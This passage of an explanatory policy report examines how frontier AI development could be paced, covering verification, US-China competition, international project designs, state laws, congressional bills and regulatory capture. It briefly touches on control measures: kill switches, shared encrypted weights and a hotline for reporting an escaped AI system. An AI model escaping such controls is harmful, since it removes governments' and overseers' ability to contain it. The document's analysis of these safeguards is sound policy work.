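Legal permission would help little if the companies couldn't tell whether their competitors were keeping to the agreement. In June 2026, according to Felstead, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It added that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Felstead notes that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to judge when a model is too dangerous to build.

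Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in companies that accept them, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's own employees. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could help rivals learn of hidden progress sooner. To do that, the evaluators would have to be free to announce that a company had broken its word, because rivals wouldn't learn of a breach reported only to the company's own board and couldn't respond to it.

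Evaluators also need to measure the right thing. An inspector who checked only whether Anthropic had started pretraining in November would have wrongly concluded that work had stopped completely, because research that could speed up later models was continuing. A waiting period is easier to check, since an evaluator can compare the date a model was ready with the date researchers began using it. But a company might get around the rule by releasing many small improvements to its staff and arguing that none was significant.

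Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models that reach a danger level without matching improvements in safety. Counting chips calls for less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe enough. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit would slow progress less each year unless someone tightened it. The limit would also restrict safety research unless it made an exemption. With an exemption, evaluators would have to decide which experiments counted as safety work, and some experiments advance both safety and capabilities.

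### The rival abroad

Even perfectly verified pacing in the United States would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Suppose the American lead is 6 to 12 months, the most that Amodei thinks is usual. If the American companies worked at half their rivals' speed, they would use up that lead in one to two years, and dangerous capabilities would arrive only 6 to 12 months later than otherwise. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, so even a 12-month lead would provide only the minimum. The delay might be slightly longer if Chinese developers depend partly on American research and slow down as well.

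Whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two would help greatly. If he is right, American companies could achieve much of the needed slowdown by themselves. Lifland doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence so soon. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would require an agreement with China. In that case, slowing down in the US would be useful mainly as preparation for the agreement.

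Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to get China to cooperate. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would seek cooperation with China while keeping American restrictions on chip exports. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

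Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, a leader that paces lets the follower catch up before both settle into the same speed. The United States would find that hard to accept, since its government and companies want to stay ahead. China may see little reason to accept limits that leave it permanently behind while American export restrictions continue. The earlier calculation, in which a leader needed only a one-in-six chance of cooperation to justify slowing down, is also less reassuring here because it treats a lost lead as lost profit, while a government may fear for its security.

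The United States and China have begun talks with modest aims. Around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. The two presidents discussed AI again in November, but no published agreement limits how fast either country may develop it. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. It would not reveal how capable the other side's unreleased models were, and each government would choose what to report.

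Verifying a slowdown between the two countries would be much harder than verifying one between American companies. Neither China nor the United States is likely to give the other's evaluators employee-like access to its laboratories. Inspectors might instead monitor large data centres and the chips in them, which are harder to hide than research results. Fudenberg and Koh also mention proposals to enforce cooperation by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres. Such a threat might deter cheating, but a government that wrongly suspected its rival could carry it out and start a conflict. Better monitoring would reduce that danger, and governments could develop and test it before agreeing on any limits, as the signers of the July statement proposed.

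## How have policy proposals weighed competition against control?

Proposals for governing advanced AI differ on who may build it, who decides on its release, and who can restrain whoever is in charge. They also differ on how to treat small developers and those that publish their models' weights. The table compares four plans for reorganising AI development with American state laws and the bills before Congress.

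| Proposal | Who may build | Who decides on release | Small and open developers | Checks on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National programme | Leading US companies with government contracts | Not specified | Can continue, but the programme gets supplies first | Congress controls the money |
| International project | Companies hired by member countries | Members, by a two-thirds vote | Free below a limit on training size | Allies' votes, divided weights, kill switches |
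| Open Global Investment | One company or several, with owners worldwide | The company, unless its host government objects | Depends on whether the government favours one company | Shareholders, courts, foreign governments |
| International halt | Nobody may build superintelligence | Governments, through agreed limits | Free below the limits | Governments verify one another's compliance |
| State laws | Anyone | The developer | The main duties fall on large companies | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits in Illinois |
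| Bills in Congress | Anyone who follows the rules | The developer, but the government can block it | Lighter duties or none, depending on the bill | Written findings, due process |

### The Manhattan Project as a model

The best-known official call for a national project is the first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and wanted the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence supplies. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so a start-up ordering the same chips would have to wait.

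Despite its name, this programme could give contracts to several companies, which could continue to compete. The recommendation doesn't specify who would own the resulting models or decide on their release, and it sets no safety conditions. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific funding plans. Such a programme could add public money to the race without the main safety benefit that supporters of a single project expect, the freedom to slow down.

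The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, which combines Energy Department resources with those of technology companies, has also been compared to the Manhattan Project. A commentary in the South China Morning Post called the comparison misleading, because the federal government owned the Manhattan Project but would be more like a tenant in this one. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objected that the government was choosing its corporate partners before settling who would own the results. Such a programme could reduce competition by favouring some companies, without giving the public much control over them.

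In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons criticises the analogy more broadly. Gibbons accepts that it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of AI companies make release decisions that could eventually harm millions. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a model for general use, after which the harm comes from what other people do with it. The Manhattan Project had one customer, and it offers no guidance on a choice that a national AI project would have to make, which is which companies, hospitals and foreign governments could use its models.

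The historian Adam Tooze adds a financial objection in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026). He argues that private wealth and debt drive today's AI race, and repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that took over AI development would therefore find it much harder to stop than the Manhattan Project, because so many people's savings would depend on it.

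### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) describes an AGI project in which the United States would run daily operations and its allies would have real influence over only a few decisions. The design is based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Forethought calls the work unfinished and doesn't currently plan to continue it.

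The project's nine founding members would be the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need its permission to train any other model using more than 10^27 operations, and would have to show that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Smaller developers could continue to work below that limit.

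Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out who would own the project:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- All countries in good standing would share 10%.
- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

Votes follow ownership, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the developer, deploying a model or publishing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. All countries other than the United States would together hold at most 48%, so allies could block a release that the United States wanted but could not force one that it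 opposed.

A weakness of the voting rules is that the United States could meet the two-thirds voting requirement by itself. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5% of those. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which is in Forethought's summary but not in its draft treaty.

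Physical controls would support the votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and its leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. A milder version would let each founding country disable only its own chips.

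The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips from joining. Its allies could also press it to join, for instance by threatening to withhold the machines that chip factories need. Forethought tentatively considers the plan feasible and desirable, but the note's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. The plan would leave most of the world's people with very little say.

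### Private companies with owners everywhere

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model relies on shareholders and property law, whereas Forethought's proposal relies on a new treaty organisation. Bostrom argues that existing property protections may be more robust than institutions invented for AGI. The host government could block unsafe products and stop work on more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke these promises.

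Wide ownership wouldn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom illustrates the model with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If 1% of the shares belonged to the top class and the rest to the bottom class, the owners of the top-class shares would receive 1% of the profits and cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but that would depend on how the company issued its shares.

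He also uses the Gini coefficient to compare how unequal ownership would be. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Ownership of the world's shares scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project belonging equally to all Americans would score about 0.96, because they make up only 4.2% of the world's population. A global company would therefore be slightly fairer by this measure, though still extremely unequal. The comparison leaves out political rights, since poor Americans can vote for the government that runs a national project, but people without savings have no vote in a company.

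Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. With several, the model resembles the present arrangement, and his advice is largely to resist nationalisation. The model's main weakness is that the host government might not keep its promises. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that a government can seriously harm a company without taking its shares.

### Forbidding everyone to build superintelligence

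Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, want governments to stop the race altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft wording for a treaty that would centralise control without creating a central developer. Governments would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to check that others were complying.

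The researchers describe many of their numerical limits as guesses that need further study. They suggest leaving such details out of the treaty, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did when it left inspection arrangements to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Flexible limits suit a technology that changes quickly, but they would give whoever revised them considerable power over small developers, because lowering a limit could make an ordinary research project illegal.

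A related draft treaty, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), would also oblige signatories to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-signatory countries. The paper finds that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case for a ban, argues much less fully for two of the necessary steps: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must adopt one now. Someone could agree that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and still prefer licensing, or a ban that began only after a specified warning sign.

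### State laws that leave the decision to developers

American states have chosen to regulate competing developers rather than replace them. California first tried a stronger approach with its 2024 bill SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have required safeguards and outside audits before release, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

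California then adopted SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November that the act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

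*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Transparency also preserves competition between methods, since each company writes its own safety plan. But a company can satisfy a disclosure rule by publishing a weak plan and following it.

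CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed and that more modest ones, modelled on what companies already did, became law. Legislators may have been sensible to require only what companies had shown to be workable, or the companies may have set the limits of their own regulation. Either way, the laws make it harder to abandon a commitment quietly, which matters now that several developers have weakened their voluntary pledges.

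### Three bills in Congress

In little more than a year, Congress has moved from trying to stop state regulation to considering stronger rules of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, narrowed the override to three specific functions.

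*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of them would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers. The July version included an emergency power that would have let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

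Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. One agency could then veto any such release, though it would have no model of its own to use. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect codify the Trump administration's current practice.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward control. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A legal limit would also avoid most of the antitrust risk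 that companies would face if they voluntarily agreed to pause together.

The outline announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes due process for developers, civil penalties for violations and a "targeted" emergency power to stop dangerous models. The commerce secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the top score on Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would gain another 21 points in that time.

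| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who evaluates models | Approval before every release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | July version sent to House committees, since revised | Independent organisations | No |
| MONITOR | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent organisations | Yes |
| SAFE AI | Discussion draft | Government staff | No, but the government can block a release |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the July version after its referral to two committees. Republican Jay Obernolte led that version with Trahan but is not formally a sponsor of the revision, so the SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three with support from both parties. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a narrower proposal described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides,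 would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their own successors.

Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which the companies had already agreed to do in the voluntary White House Accord. An administration can act faster than Congress this way, but the next one can reverse the policy just as quickly.

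### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have been asking whether a few large technology companies already control the smaller ones. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. It worried that companies with power over chips, data or customers could use these links to weaken competitors.

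The CMA then examined several partnerships individually but blocked none. It decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic didn't qualify for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and cautioned that the partnership might still raise competition concerns.

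In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The large companies had gained rights to a share of revenue and some say in the AI developers' decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the large companies' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, reduce other companies' access to chips and workers, and reveal sensitive information to a partner that was also a competitor.

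These findings weaken the claim that three leading companies amount to three independent centres of power. But breaking up the partnerships could concentrate power further, because OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous amounts of computing power and might fall behind Google without it. Competition law also does little to address catastrophic risk. A competition authority that created two more frontier developers would count this as a benefit to customers, but in most of the race models it would increase the danger.

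In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed legislation on competition between AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) says the aim is to give people and businesses real choices and to avoid a market dominated by a few major players. Such rules could help small companies that build products on existing models. They would do less for a company that wanted to train a frontier model, because it would still have to find billions of dollars for chips.

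### How regulation can protect large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Even without bribery, a sensible rule can favour large firms if it costs every firm about the same.

The table shows three hypothetical AI companies that each make a profit of 10% of revenue before they pay for compliance. A new law then requires audits, security measures and reports that cost each company $20 million a year.

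| Company's revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the law | Profit if everyone must comply | Profit if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | $2 billion | $1.98 billion | $1.98 billion |
| $1 billion | 2% | $100 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| $100 million | 20% | $10 million | Loss of $10 million | $10 million |

Without an exemption, the largest company may even gain. At a 10% profit margin, it needs $200 million in extra sales to recover its $20 million. It would get those sales if two companies like the smallest one closed and all their customers moved to it.

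Waiting for approval can cost a new company more than paperwork does. A start-up that spends $30 million a month on staff and chips would lose $90 million during a three-month review of its first product, while an established company would keep selling its existing models. To leave room for newcomers, a licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's would therefore need strict deadlines as well as exemptions.

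### Who accuses the supporters of pacing

Howard warned in his 2023 essay that licensing would leave a few companies in control of AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. The administration made a similar charge against the plans for a joint slowdown when it described the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging".

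In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a legislative plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block models that failed, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules "to lock in its own dominance".

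Some details of Amodei's position are hard to explain as a plan to shut out competitors. He would limit the government's blocking power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed every regulation. Large companies have much to lose from both. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would be more likely to ask for one lenient federal law and immunity for anyone who complied with it.

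Anthropic could still benefit from rules it sincerely believes in. It already employs the safety staff that a testing law would require, and customers may trust a company that has passed a government test. How limits on the pace of AI development would affect its lead depends on which developers they cover. If every developer had to slow down equally, Anthropic would stay at or near the top of the field. If the limits applied only at the frontier, followers could catch up, and the leaders would lose part of their advantage. Because motives are difficult to prove, legislators can judge a rule more reliably by working out whom it would burden.

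### Do thresholds spare newcomers?

Defenders of frontier laws usually answer the charge of regulatory capture by saying that the laws exempt nearly everyone. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the tiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register. A third tier of "very large" developers would face even heavier duties.

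These limits leave newcomers a lot of room. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. If a company spent nothing else on development, it could pay for seven such training runs in three years without reaching $1 billion. The bill's supporters emphasised this. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, says that tying the rules to large investments lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes another sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that the bill covered only a "handful of companies".

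Laws without a threshold also apply to small firms. California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, covers start-ups, open-source developers and frontier companies equally, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The criticism that regulation hurts start-ups therefore applies better to AB 2013 than to the frontier laws. Small firms also have more trouble than large ones with different rules in every state, which is the most reasonable argument for a single national standard.

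Thresholds also have drawbacks. In the example above, a company with just under $500 million in revenue makes almost $50 million in profit. Once it crosses the threshold and pays $20 million for compliance, it needs $700 million in revenue to make that much again. It might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Phasing in the duties, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers do, makes each increase smaller.

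A threshold can also exempt the wrong company. A well-funded laboratory that trained frontier models but had no revenue would avoid the heavier duties in New York and under the July FRONTIER Act, however much it spent. Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. If developers each year need only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year could be matched next year by one that falls below a 10^26 threshold. Since one careless developer can create more risk than many careful ones, regulators would do better to test what a model can do whenever a small company appears to be near the frontier.

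Developers that publish their weights are harder to regulate. Nobody can recall published weights, so any useful check has to come before publication. Liability would also be a greater burden for these developers, who can't control what happens to the copies. If the SAFE AI Act held them responsible for any harm the copies caused, some might stop publishing weights. Legislators could avoid this by making the developer liable for faults it could have found before release, and the user liable for changes made afterwards.

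Auditors can also be captured if, like the emissions-testing garages, they depend on business from those they inspect. The July FRONTIER Act would have licensed the verification organisations and required an annual report to Congress on their independence from the AI industry. The report might reveal a lack of independence, but having the regulator assign auditors to companies would do more to prevent it.
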